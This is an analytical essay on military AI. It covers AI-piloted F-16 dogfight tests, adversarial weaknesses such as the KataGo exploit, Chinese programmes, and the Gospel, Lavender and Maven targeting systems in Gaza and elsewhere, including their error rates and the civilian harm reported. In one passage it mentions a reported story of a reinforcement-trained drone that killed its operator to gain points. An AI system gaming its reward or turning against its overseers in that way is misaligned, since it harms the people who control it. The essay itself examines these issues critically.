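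Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reported that Hegseth asked in October for $50 billion to mass-produce autonomous and robotic systems. That is about fifty times what Replicator cost. The new command may well fix some of the delays that held Replicator back. But it is supposed to field autonomous systems quickly, and its success will depend partly on how demanding the reviews in Directive 3000.09 remain after Hegseth rewrites them.

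### Software in the cockpit

Air combat provides the best evidence for the argument from speed. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. In August 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

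The programs learned by reinforcement learning, the kind of points-based training in Colonel Hamilton's story of the drone that killed its operator. At each moment the program receives the positions and speeds of both aircraft and chooses how to move the controls. The simulator then calculates where the two aircraft go next. The program might gain points for getting behind its opponent and lose them for hitting the ground. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an entry in the 2020 contest that switched between several policies during the fight, each specialised for one aspect of the fight.

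Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that developers ran "billions" of simulations, in which the software consistently beat human pilots. But the simulations did not include the aircraft's structural limits, so the software could make turns that would damage a real F-16. Engineers added these limits before the dogfights in the air.

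The test aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. AI programs first flew it on 12 flights between December 1 and 16, 2022, according to Air Force Research Laboratory's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet* (2023). The opponents and weapons on these flights were simulated. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulator results. By September 2023, the number of flights had reached 21 and engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

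That month the X-62A flew against a piloted F-16. It started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking ones, and finally met the F-16 nose to nose. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). At that speed, covering 2,000 feet takes just over a second.

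Pilots on board could disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights. The software had "safety trips" to prevent collisions, flying outside the aircraft's limits and unauthorised use of weapons, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024). Officials said the AI broke none of the training rules.

They did not say who won, and the programme manager told reporters that the result was classified. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall as saying in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but he did not explain the structure. An executive of Shield AI, one of the developers, claimed that its AI pilot won 99.9% of engagements, also without giving the conditions. The tests are good evidence that software can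 fly hard manoeuvres near another aircraft without breaking safety rules, but the public evidence that it would win a real battle is much weaker.

On July 25, 2023, between the first X-62A flights and the dogfights, AI flew an XQ-58A Valkyrie jet drone for three hours. The software had trained for millions of simulated hours and flown ten times on the X-62A. Engineers had also connected it to the drone's hardware on the ground, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023). The War Zone reported that the drone stayed within test ranges over the Gulf of Mexico. The laboratory said the flight had proved a "multi-layer safety framework" and the AI had solved a "tactically relevant 'challenge problem'", but it described neither in any detail.

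Kendall drew a sweeping conclusion from such work: "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose." He said a good pilot takes a few tenths of a second to react, while software takes about a microsecond. At 1,200 miles per hour, an aircraft covers more than 500 feet in three tenths of a second, so the difference in reaction time is a strong reason to let software fly in a dogfight. But somebody usually has to decide whether the other aircraft is an enemy before the dogfight begins, often from many miles away. A pilot or controller could make that decision and then leave the flying to the software. Kendall's argument applies to the choice of target only when an unidentified aircraft appears at close range.

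### Testing against an enemy who adapts

Suppose engineers fire 300 identical artillery fuzes and all of them work. If fuzes fail independently, the engineers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such fuzes will fail. This result applies to the next thousand fuzes because they will be nearly the same and soldiers will use them in much the same way.

A learned program's measured accuracy holds only in situations like those in the test, and an enemy will look for others. Suppose an anti-ship drone attacks the right target 99% of the time, but only 20% of the time when a barge carries a certain arrangement of metal reflectors. If such barges appear in 1% of the tests, the drone still scores about 98% overall. An enemy who discovers the weakness will put reflectors on every barge, and the drone's accuracy will fall to 20%. Enemies adapt to conventional weapons too, for example by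 thickening their armour, but engineers can usually calculate the effect of thicker armour.

Very strong programs can have weaknesses like this. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to search for flaws in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. They reported in 2023 that their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned its strategy and beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15. The strategy was so odd that ordinary opponents had not exposed the flaw. An enemy that captures a drone with its software intact could run the same kind of search.

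The X-62A had no real-world sensors and faced no contested environment or uncooperative adversary, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot. Its human opponent in September 2023 was certainly trying to win, but under training rules and without decoys or jamming. Later programmes will test software with several aircraft and incomplete information, partly on ordinary F-16s.

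Simulation can fill only some of the gaps. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) explains that real flight data are scarce, expensive and often classified, and that more of a program's training carries over to real flight when the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are closer to the real ones. Such a simulation depends heavily on knowing how an enemy's newest missile performs, which the enemy will try to hide. The paper also notes that research on larger formations still rewards each aircraft individually, so the reward gives a program no information about its ally. This is a serious gap in the research needed to build a swarm.

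Updates add to the work of testing. Engineers reprogrammed the X-62A's AI almost daily, so a test result from one week might not apply to the next week's program. The head of the Air Force's test pilot school said in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning programs for systems that an aircraft needs to fly safely. The pressure to update would be greater in a war, because a new version might be the only way to counter a new decoy.

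### China's programmes

Much of the public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from state media, journal articles and procurement notices. In 2021 Chinese state media reported that an AI program had beaten an experienced fighter pilot, Fang Guoyu, in a simulator. In early 2023 Chinese researchers reported that in a real dogfight between two small drones, the one flown by AI beat the one steered by a person on the ground in about 90 seconds. The drones fought some months before the X-62A's dogfights but were much simpler aircraft.

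Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy studied 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They estimated that China's armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The purchases included autonomous vehicles and software for analyzing intelligence and predicting when equipment would need repair. Secret contracts would not appear in such a study, so actual spending was probably higher.

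Sam Bresnick, at the same centre, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles in 2024 and found that Chinese defence experts saw serious obstacles, including poor data and difficulties in testing. American engineers describe similar problems. The Chinese experts may exaggerate the obstacles to get funding, but the articles are still evidence against the idea that China has an autonomous force ready to deploy.

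China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The parade did not show whether the machines could choose targets or whether a commander would allow it.

### Whether a rival's progress leaves no choice

The arms-race argument is that if China builds weapons that choose their own targets, the United States must do the same or lose. Neither side knows enough about the other to be sure this is the situation. Hicks and Sherman say they publicised Replicator's purpose and timetable to deter China, and kept most of the details secret to protect the systems. Chinese planners therefore learned that thousands of autonomous machines were coming, but not what the machines would decide for themselves. Chinese state television covered the announcement within days, and a year later broadcast a half-hour programme about the American "conspiracy".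 A cautious planner on either side will assume the worst and may ask for similar weapons, which the other side can then cite as proof of the danger.

The cost of restraint also depends on the task:

| Task | What waiting for a person costs | Would one side lose much by insisting on it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvring in a close dogfight | Tenths of a second, repeatedly | Yes |
| Shooting down incoming missiles | Possibly the only chance to fire | Yes |
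| Finding and attacking warships far away under jamming | The attack may be impossible | Sometimes |
| Attacking vehicles or people in a town | Seconds or minutes per attack | Usually not much |
| Launching nuclear weapons | Minutes | No, if submarines can retaliate later |

Software can manoeuvre an aircraft without deciding to attack, and navies have used supervised automatic guns against missiles for decades. In both cases, a country can have the speed it needs without letting weapons search for people. In a town, human checks may mean missing some chances to attack, but they also prevent attacks that would waste weapons and kill civilians. China's progress does little to change that, because Chinese drones that choose their own targets do not make unchecked American drones any better at telling soldiers from civilians.

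Careful testing is also a small concession. Skipping tests might put a weapon in service a year earlier, but if the weapon has a flaw like KataGo's, the enemy may benefit more than the side that bought it.

Long-range attacks on warships are the hardest case. There are few civilians on the open sea, warships are comparatively easy to recognise, and a side whose drones need a radio link could lose the battle. Both countries might prefer that neither had drones that hunt ships by themselves, since such drones could start a fight by mistake. But a ban would be difficult to verify, because a permitted drone and a forbidden one could differ only in a software setting. Rules about where the drones may go would be easier to check. If the two navies agreed to keep armed drones at least ten kilometres from each other's ships in peacetime, each navy's radar would usually show whether the other was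 complying.

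## Gaza from October 2023: targets recommended by software

On October 7, 2023, fighters led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 240 hostages into Gaza. Israel began bombing Gaza the same day. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reports that by mid-December Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in the territory, which has about 2.3 million residents. Software had recommended many of these targets. Officers approved the strikes and pilots dropped the bombs, so the software was decision support, not an autonomous weapon. The dispute is over how much the officers checked the recommendations before approving them.

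It is unclear how many strikes began with a recommendation from software. The Washington Post reported that the army credited one tool, the Gospel, with helping it bomb 12,000 targets by November 2. But the army had struck only about 15,000 targets by November 10, so 12,000 may be close to the total it had struck by November 2. "Helping" could also mean anything from finding a building to confirming its address.

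The army has described the procedures its analysts are supposed to follow. Most of the evidence on what they actually did comes from anonymous officers, because it is a crime in Israel to describe military technology without permission.

| Tool | Input | Output | Human step | Who has described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire Factory | Targets that officers have already approved | Bomb loads, priorities, assignments to aircraft, a timetable | Operators approve each target and raid plan | Unnamed army officials; a named former adviser |
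| The Gospel | Intercepted messages, satellite and drone pictures, other sensor data | Buildings and sites that may have a military use | An analyst investigates, an intelligence officer approves, a commander decides | The army; named former officials; anonymous officers |
| Lavender | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents | A score for each person's likely membership of an armed group | Army: an analyst investigates independently. Officers: often only a check that the target was male | Anonymous officers; the army, which calls it a database |
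| "Where's Daddy?" | The locations of listed people, apparently from their phones | An alert when someone enters the family home | An officer marks the house for bombing | Anonymous officers |

### Fire Factory and the Gospel

In July 2023, before the war, a Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times (2023) described Fire Factory. The program calculates how many bombs a raid needs, ranks the approved targets, assigns thousands of them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. This is mostly scheduling, and it seems the least troubling of the four uses because someone has already chosen the targets.

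Fire Factory can still cause harm if the target approvals are old. Tal Mimran, who has advised the Israeli government on targeting, and Gal Dahan have described it as merging the development of targets with the choice of weapons. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, objects that the staff who identify targets should be separate from the staff who plan the strikes, so that each can check the other. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied in a comment on the article that the two groups routinely work together and that separating them would put civilians at greater risk. Cox is probably right that they should work together. But somebody still has to review each approval before the raid, because a house that held a rocket workshop in 2021 may hold displaced families in 2023.

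The Gospel, *Habsora* in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other sites as targets. According to The Washington Post, it combines the results of hundreds of predictive programs that draw on a shared store of intelligence. One program searched thousands of satellite pictures for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. An analyst can check this kind of result by looking at the picture. A former officer said that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

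The Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2024), describe the Gospel and Lavender on a web page last updated on October 19, 2026. They say that the Gospel only suggests objects for an analyst to research. By their account, the analyst must examine the sources behind the suggestion and may not rely on it alone, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

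Former officials have said more about speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 11-day war of May 2021 the new system produced 100 a day. Taken literally, that is 730 times as fast. Mimran told Brumfiel that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and related programs suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days, which would be 50 to 120 times as fast. The 2021 record fits Mimran's estimate better, since about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck reportedly came from the Gospel. Neither estimate includes the share of suggestions that were correct.

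The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes military cooperation with Israel, reported that the Gospel's training data in 2021 lacked the candidate targets that analysts had examined and rejected. The army had saved only examples of actual targets. Such data includes many command posts but few of the ordinary offices that analysts at first mistook for them, and those offices are the most useful examples for training. Blaise Misztal, the institute's vice president for policy, hoped that the army had since corrected this.

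+972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published *‘A mass assassination factory’* in November 2023, drawing on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said the Gospel also recommended the private homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. A former officer said someone would look at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Five sources said the file on each home included the number of civilians a strike would probably kill. The army replied that it attacks only military targets, that Hamas operates from among civilians, and that it had made more than 25,000 phone calls to warn people near targets.

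### A score for almost everyone

The second investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), appeared in April 2024 and relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described Lavender as working roughly like this:

1. The developers supply data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad.
2. The program learns which features those people share. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had suggested some in a 2021 book, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.
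3. The program looks for the same features in surveillance data on the rest of the population and gives almost every resident a rating from 1 to 100.
4. *Officers choose a threshold*, and people who score above it become potential targets.

At its peak the list had 37,000 people on it. About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., described having "zero added value as a human" and spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm from the voice that the person was male.

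According to B., most of the mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Lavender also flagged people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, as well as police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, whose communications resembled those of militants. A source who had worked with the developers said the developers had used the label "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. The program would have learned to treat people like them as targets.

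The army rejects most of this. In a statement published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify every target.

The denial that Lavender makes predictions is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. The speaker, a colonel, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel said, adding that people make the final decisions. Three people familiar with Israeli systems later told The Washington Post that Lavender gives each person a score. The October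 2026 version of the army's page does not repeat that denial. It still describes Lavender as a database, which would be consistent with the three people's account if the database includes scores.

The page also denies that the tools selected targets autonomously, a claim it attributes to media reports. The officers had not claimed this. They said that people approved the targets with hardly any checking. If officers followed the army's rules, their checks took much more than 20 seconds. The page does not say how long reviews took in October 2023 or how often analysts rejected a suggestion.

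The Washington Post's December 2024 investigation, based on more than a dozen sources, gives a more mixed picture. Reviews took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but the army cut this to one when the war began. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction, and at times the only check was that the target was male. These accounts support the claim that officers skipped checks, but not that they always did. Senior commanders could not see whether a recommendation came from a program or a human source, so they did not know which ones needed a closer look.

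Elliott suggests that both sides may be telling the truth, because the army is describing how it designed the tools and the officers are describing how they used them under pressure. Cox warns against trusting unnamed sources. The warning is partly justified, since the same few people may have spoken to several newspapers, but the colonel's lecture and the army's own figures do not depend on unnamed sources.

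### Finding the person at home

To locate people on Lavender's list for airstrikes, officers entered their names into tracking programs, one of which was called "Where's Daddy?", and received an alert when a person entered the family home. One source once added about 1,200 people without asking anyone, because the number of attacks had fallen. The army's page does not mention this system.

The alert could be hours old by the time of the attack. In *Lavender*, an edited Spanish version of the investigation, Abraham (2024) quotes an officer whose target was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved to another house with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) says that phone locations are too inaccurate for such decisions, especially after the bombing damaged Gaza's networks.

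The army also had to estimate how many civilians were inside a targeted house. According to Abraham's sources, a program took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house with ten residents counted as five people. A soldier described to The Washington Post a similar method used for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program estimated how many people were in a district from phones connecting to a nearby tower, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, the building showed green and could go to a commander for a decision.

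Suppose that 10,000 people normally live in the district and 5,000 have stayed, half of them children without phones or adults whose batteries are flat. The tower picks up 2,500 phones, so the program estimates that 25% of residents remain when the true figure is 50%. Even a correct average would reveal little about a single house, because families who have lost their homes crowd into the buildings that still stand. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

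The best documentary evidence of these estimates is data that the army published by accident. Human Rights Watch found it in May 2024 in the source code of the army's evacuation website. The data appeared to come from systems for tracking the population and projecting civilian harm, and it listed the most common family names in each block.

### Ten percent of what?

The reported error rate of 10% means little until one knows what it is a percentage of. The following numbers are hypothetical and are not an estimate of Lavender's performance. Suppose that 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents are fighters, and that a test finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

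| | Fighters | Other residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27,000 | 22,700 | 49,700 |
| Not flagged | 3,000 | 2,247,300 | 2,250,300 |
| Total | 30,000 | 2,270,000 | 2,300,000 |

share of flags that are wrong = 22,700 / 49,700 ≈ 46%

This program's "error rate" could mean the share of fighters it misses (10%), the share of other residents it wrongly flags (1%) or the share of its flags that are wrong (46%). The last figure matters most to an officer about to bomb a house. It is so high because other residents outnumber fighters by about 76 to 1.

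If the officers' account of the sample is accurate, the army used the right denominator, because it checked people whom Lavender had already flagged. About 3,700 of the 37,000 flags would then have been wrong, and Lavender would be far more precise than the imaginary program. But a small increase in the share of residents wrongly flagged greatly reduces this kind of precision. For 90% of its flags to be right, a program that finds 27,000 fighters can wrongly flag at most 3,000 other residents, or 0.13% of them. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, 46% of its flags would be wrong.

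The 90% also applies only to the threshold that the army tested. B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold. Suppose that lowering it adds 1,000 fighters to the list, along with another 0.2% of other residents, or 4,540 people. Fighters would still make up 79% of the whole list, but 82% of the people just added would not be fighters. An officer who relied on the original test result would greatly overestimate the accuracy of the new names.

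The sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. If 900 of 1,000 flagged people are affiliated but 150 of those are police officers or clerks, the program is 90% right about affiliation and 75% right about who is a fighter. The checkers may have drawn this distinction carefully, but nobody has published what they counted as correct.

### Faults in the software and choices by commanders

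Some of the reported harm came from software faults. According to The Washington Post, an internal audit found that programs for processing Arabic misinterpreted important slang. Hamas members sometimes said "watermelon" to mean a bomb, and an early system could not tell these conversations from ones about fruit. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported, in an investigation carried by Fortune (2025), that the army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen steeply after the October attack and that faulty data could cause errors in the systems that select targets. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit, after reports that Unit 8200 had used the company's cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls.

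But even a perfect list would have left much of the harm in place. Suppose that the air force bombs 100 houses, each containing one flagged man and five relatives, and that everyone inside dies. If ten of the men are not fighters, mistaken identity accounts for 60 civilian deaths, the ten men and their 50 relatives. Another 450 civilians die beside men who really were fighters. A program that made no mistakes would have prevented 60 of the 510 civilian deaths. The other 450 follow from decisions about whom to attack, where, and with what:

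| Reported choice | Who reported it | The army's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking junior members of Hamas at home, usually at night | Anonymous officers | There was no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes |
| Accepting up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior member, and over 100 for some commanders | Anonymous officers | Commanders assess each strike individually |
| Using only unguided bombs against junior members | Three anonymous officers | Aircraft release such bombs precisely, and a clear majority of munitions are guided |

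In earlier wars, the sources said, the army had attacked people at home only if they were senior commanders. Extending this to every member of the armed wing was a policy decision, and the army turned to Lavender partly because it had not kept track of junior members. An officer said the army used unguided bombs because it would be a waste to use expensive ones on "unimportant people". The army's point about guided munitions may also be true. An American intelligence estimate from December 2023 put the unguided share at about 45%, so most were guided. But an average for the whole war does not show what the air force used against junior members.

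The evidence on how many civilian deaths the army permitted is stronger than the evidence for most of the other claims. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports that at 1 p.m. on October 7 the military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each strike. Officers said they gained permission about two weeks later to adopt Lavender's list. Mimran said that in 2014 the army had accepted one civilian death for a senior militant. An American general who helped run the air war against the Islamic State said the usual figure for a low-level commander was zero.

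During the first five days, the army classed 1,329 of its 2,687 targets as "power targets", a category of high-rise blocks and public buildings. The choice of these targets had little to do with identifying militants. Sources who had worked on such targets in earlier wars said the aim was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The army said all of these attacks had legitimate military targets.

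The officers' accounts also conflict on dates, so it is difficult to say how many people died because of Lavender. One source said that mass bombing of junior members happened only in the first week or two. Others said that the army approved automatic use of the list about two weeks into the war, and that the list of people to track grew further after ground troops entered Gaza in late October. If the first source is right, officers both adopted the list automatically and bombed from it on a large scale for only a short time.

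The software still mattered because it let the army apply the policy to far more people. Officers had been able to investigate a few dozen senior commanders by hand, but could not have done so for tens of thousands of junior members. A rule that allows 20 civilian deaths is far more dangerous when it covers 37,000 people than when it covers 40. "Because of the system, the targets never end," one officer said. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence institute, concludes that the army used the tools more for speed than for accuracy.

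Supporters see speed as humane. Misztal told The Washington Post that the faster Israel can find and destroy enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer people will die. The early pace did not produce a short war in Gaza. Fighting went on until a ceasefire in October 2025, though it might have lasted even longer without the software. The army says its tools have reduced civilian harm and made targeting more accurate, but it has not published figures that would let anyone check this.

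B. defended Lavender much as Ronald Arkin had argued for robots, saying that a statistical mechanism was more trustworthy than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". But people who had just lost friends were also choosing the threshold and how many civilian deaths to accept. B. added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier", which was what critics of killing without passion had worried about.

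### How the law applies

The army and its critics agree on much of the law, although the International Committee of the Red Cross counts fewer members of an armed group as fighters than Israel does. Police officers and civil defence workers are normally civilians. Checking that a target is male removes women from the list but does not protect a civilian man whom the software flagged by mistake. Under the army's own rules, inclusion in Lavender is not enough to make someone a target. If officers bombed people based only on a score and a male voice, they broke those rules, and very probably the law as well.

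No legal threshold settles whether a target list that is 90% right is good enough. The law does not require certainty, which human analysts cannot provide either. It requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, which may mean only a few seconds of checking if a launcher is about to fire. A man asleep at home poses no such immediate threat, and officers who wait seven hours between the alert and the bombing have time to check whether he is still there. One officer argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time. The army did have too few analysts to check tens of thousands of names, but it could have dealt with the shortage by bombing fewer houses.

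The duty of precaution also covers the choice of weapons and the timing of strikes. An army may save its guided bombs for targets that need them, and Israel feared a second war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. But the officers' reason for using unguided bombs was that the targets were unimportant. Under the rule of proportionality, that counts against the strikes, because hitting an unimportant target brings little military gain to weigh against the civilian deaths.

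A fixed limit on civilian deaths is not unlawful in itself. The order of October 7 may have worked like the American cut-off values in Iraq, which only determined who had to approve a strike. The order's legality depends on whether an officer still weighed each strike below the limit, as the law requires, or whether every strike with fewer than 20 expected deaths went ahead automatically. The army says each strike was weighed, but one officer said, "In practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist." Even with an individual assessment, it is hard to see how killing one off-duty foot soldier could normally justify 20 civilian deaths.

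An honest mistake about who is in a house is not a crime, but that defence is weaker for a commander who knows that the estimate comes from counting phones, since small children obviously do not carry them.

People remain legally responsible for the strikes because they chose the threshold, dropped one of the two required pieces of intelligence, set the limit on civilian deaths and ordered the attacks. But the right person might not be held accountable for a wrongful strike, since the file may include the name of the analyst who spent 20 seconds on it but not the officer who lowered the threshold that morning. Mimran told Brumfiel that analysts under pressure are more likely to accept whatever the machine recommends, a tendency that experiments on automation bias have tested.

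Human Rights Watch concluded that if Israeli forces acted on the tools' recommendations without sufficient scrutiny, and civilians were harmed as a result, the forces violated the laws of war. It could not document when or where the army had used the tools, or what other intelligence its officers had consulted. The army did not answer the detailed questions the organization sent in May 2024.

Some of these questions might be answerable from the army's computer logs, if they recorded each person's score, the threshold that day and how long an officer had the file open. The results of the strikes would be harder to establish. In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls after an attack to learn who had died. Abraham's sources said that the army dropped this step for junior targets to save time. For many of these strikes, the officers did not know how many civilians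 they had killed or whether the man on the list was dead. IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, lists the lack of such assessments among its concerns, because the army could have used them to improve the tools.

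## Project Maven, from image labelling to the war with Iran

The American counterpart of the Israeli tools is the Maven Smart System, which American forces used most heavily in the 2026 war with Iran. It grew out of Project Maven, which Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work started in April 2017 under a Marine intelligence officer, Colonel Drew Cukor. The project's first task was to recognise objects in drone video. American forces had more cameras flying over Iraq and Afghanistan than analysts to watch the footage, and some of it was never watched. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites the technology chief of a satellite company, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

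By December 2017 people had labelled 150,000 images by hand, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. Google was helping to build the recognition software. In the spring of 2018, thousands of its employees signed a letter against the work, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. The work continued after the protest, and Palantir soon became the main industry partner.

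### From drone video to artillery

Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely to weapons, and found willing partners in the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. According to *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study (Probasco 2024), programmers from at least 21 companies improved the software in 90-day cycles, and soldiers tested it in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. The Maven Smart System came out of these exercises. Some intelligence officials resented the change of direction, probably in part because it used money they had planned to spend on analysis.

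In 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures, took over the image-recognition work, and the work became a "program of record", a permanent programme in the Pentagon's budget. CSIS dates the division of responsibilities to 2022, when the Pentagon announced it. The Pentagon's AI office paid for licences for the Smart System, the software that officers see on their screens, until March 9, 2026. On that day, ten days into the war with Iran, a memo ordered that the Smart System also become a program of record.

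### What the software does and what people approve

Before Maven, Cukor said, staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. The system puts the data on one map. The version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals. CSIS and Probasco describe roughly this sequence:

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
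|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks possible targets in satellite or drone pictures with a yellow box | An analyst confirms or corrects the label |
| Nomination | Brings together the intelligence on the object and puts it in a queue | Staff decide whether it is a lawful target and how important it is |
| Matching | Ranks aircraft or guns by time to strike, distance and fuel | An officer chooses one |
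| Approval | Sends the request up the chain of command | A commander authorises or refuses the strike |
| Assessment | Shows pictures of the result and stores the report | An analyst judges the damage |

The approvals come from Army doctrine, and the software would work without them. Directive 3000.09 does not require them for a program that only recommends targets. Targets can also skip the first step. A building already in an intelligence database that people compiled years earlier can enter the queue without a person or a recognition program looking at a recent picture of it.

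Palantir later added language models through the platform it had shown in its 2023 video, and staff can use them to look for patterns in thousands of detections. An official at the geospatial agency told Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Neither figure measures how many of the targets were correct.

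### Tanks in the snow

Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. The system's training pictures came disproportionately from deserts. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against dark green jungle. In Ukraine, the software also had trouble with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

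Soldiers sometimes noticed such problems. Probasco describes a unit that saw the program perform worse when the weather changed and had the developers improve it. Other operators switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. These responses were sensible, but they depend on operators being able to tell that the software is getting worse, which is easier in an exercise because the tanks' locations are known.

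A program that recognises a smaller share of tanks than a person does can still find more tanks, because it can go through more pictures. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 pictures contain a tank, and that analysts have time to look at 10,000 pictures chosen at random. They would see about 100 tanks and identify 84. The software would go through all the pictures and find 600 of the 1,000 tanks. If it also marked 1% of the pictures without a tank, it would produce 990 false alarms, and only 38% of the marked pictures would contain a tank. Analysts would have time to check all 1,590 marked pictures. If they sent them to the artillery unchecked, most of the targets would not be tanks.

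The published percentages do not include the rate of false alarms, so nobody outside the programme can do this calculation with real numbers. They also leave out civilians, and software can correctly identify a tank but miss a family sheltering in the house beside it.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted figure on Maven is Probasco's report that about 20 people using it in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many officers consider it the most efficient in the country's history.

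She does not say how many targets either cell handled or how long each one took, because the system is still in use and she thought these details should not be published. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one exercise in June 2023. Erik Kurilla, the general who championed the project, judged it by the efficiency of targeting. Such an exercise cannot measure civilian harm, because no civilians live at the practice targets. The company engineers who sat beside the soldiers would also not always be available in a war.

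The 2003 invasion is also a poor standard for accuracy, and matching its performance with a hundredth of the staff would save labour without making the strikes any better. American aircraft made 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, the kind of fleeting target that such a cell handles. Human Rights Watch concluded later that year that the strikes had killed dozens of civilians and none of the intended leaders.

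Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions to choose or dismiss targets in an hour. A team of 20 would have 72 seconds for each decision if only one person reviewed it. That may be enough time to dismiss a tractor, but it is very little time to decide whether to bomb a building.

### Iraq and Syria, February 2024

On February 2, 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a drone attack that had killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that image recognition had helped to find targets for these strikes, and that people had checked its suggestions. But in an exercise the previous year, Moore said, software for recommending weapons and plans of attack had often done worse than people.

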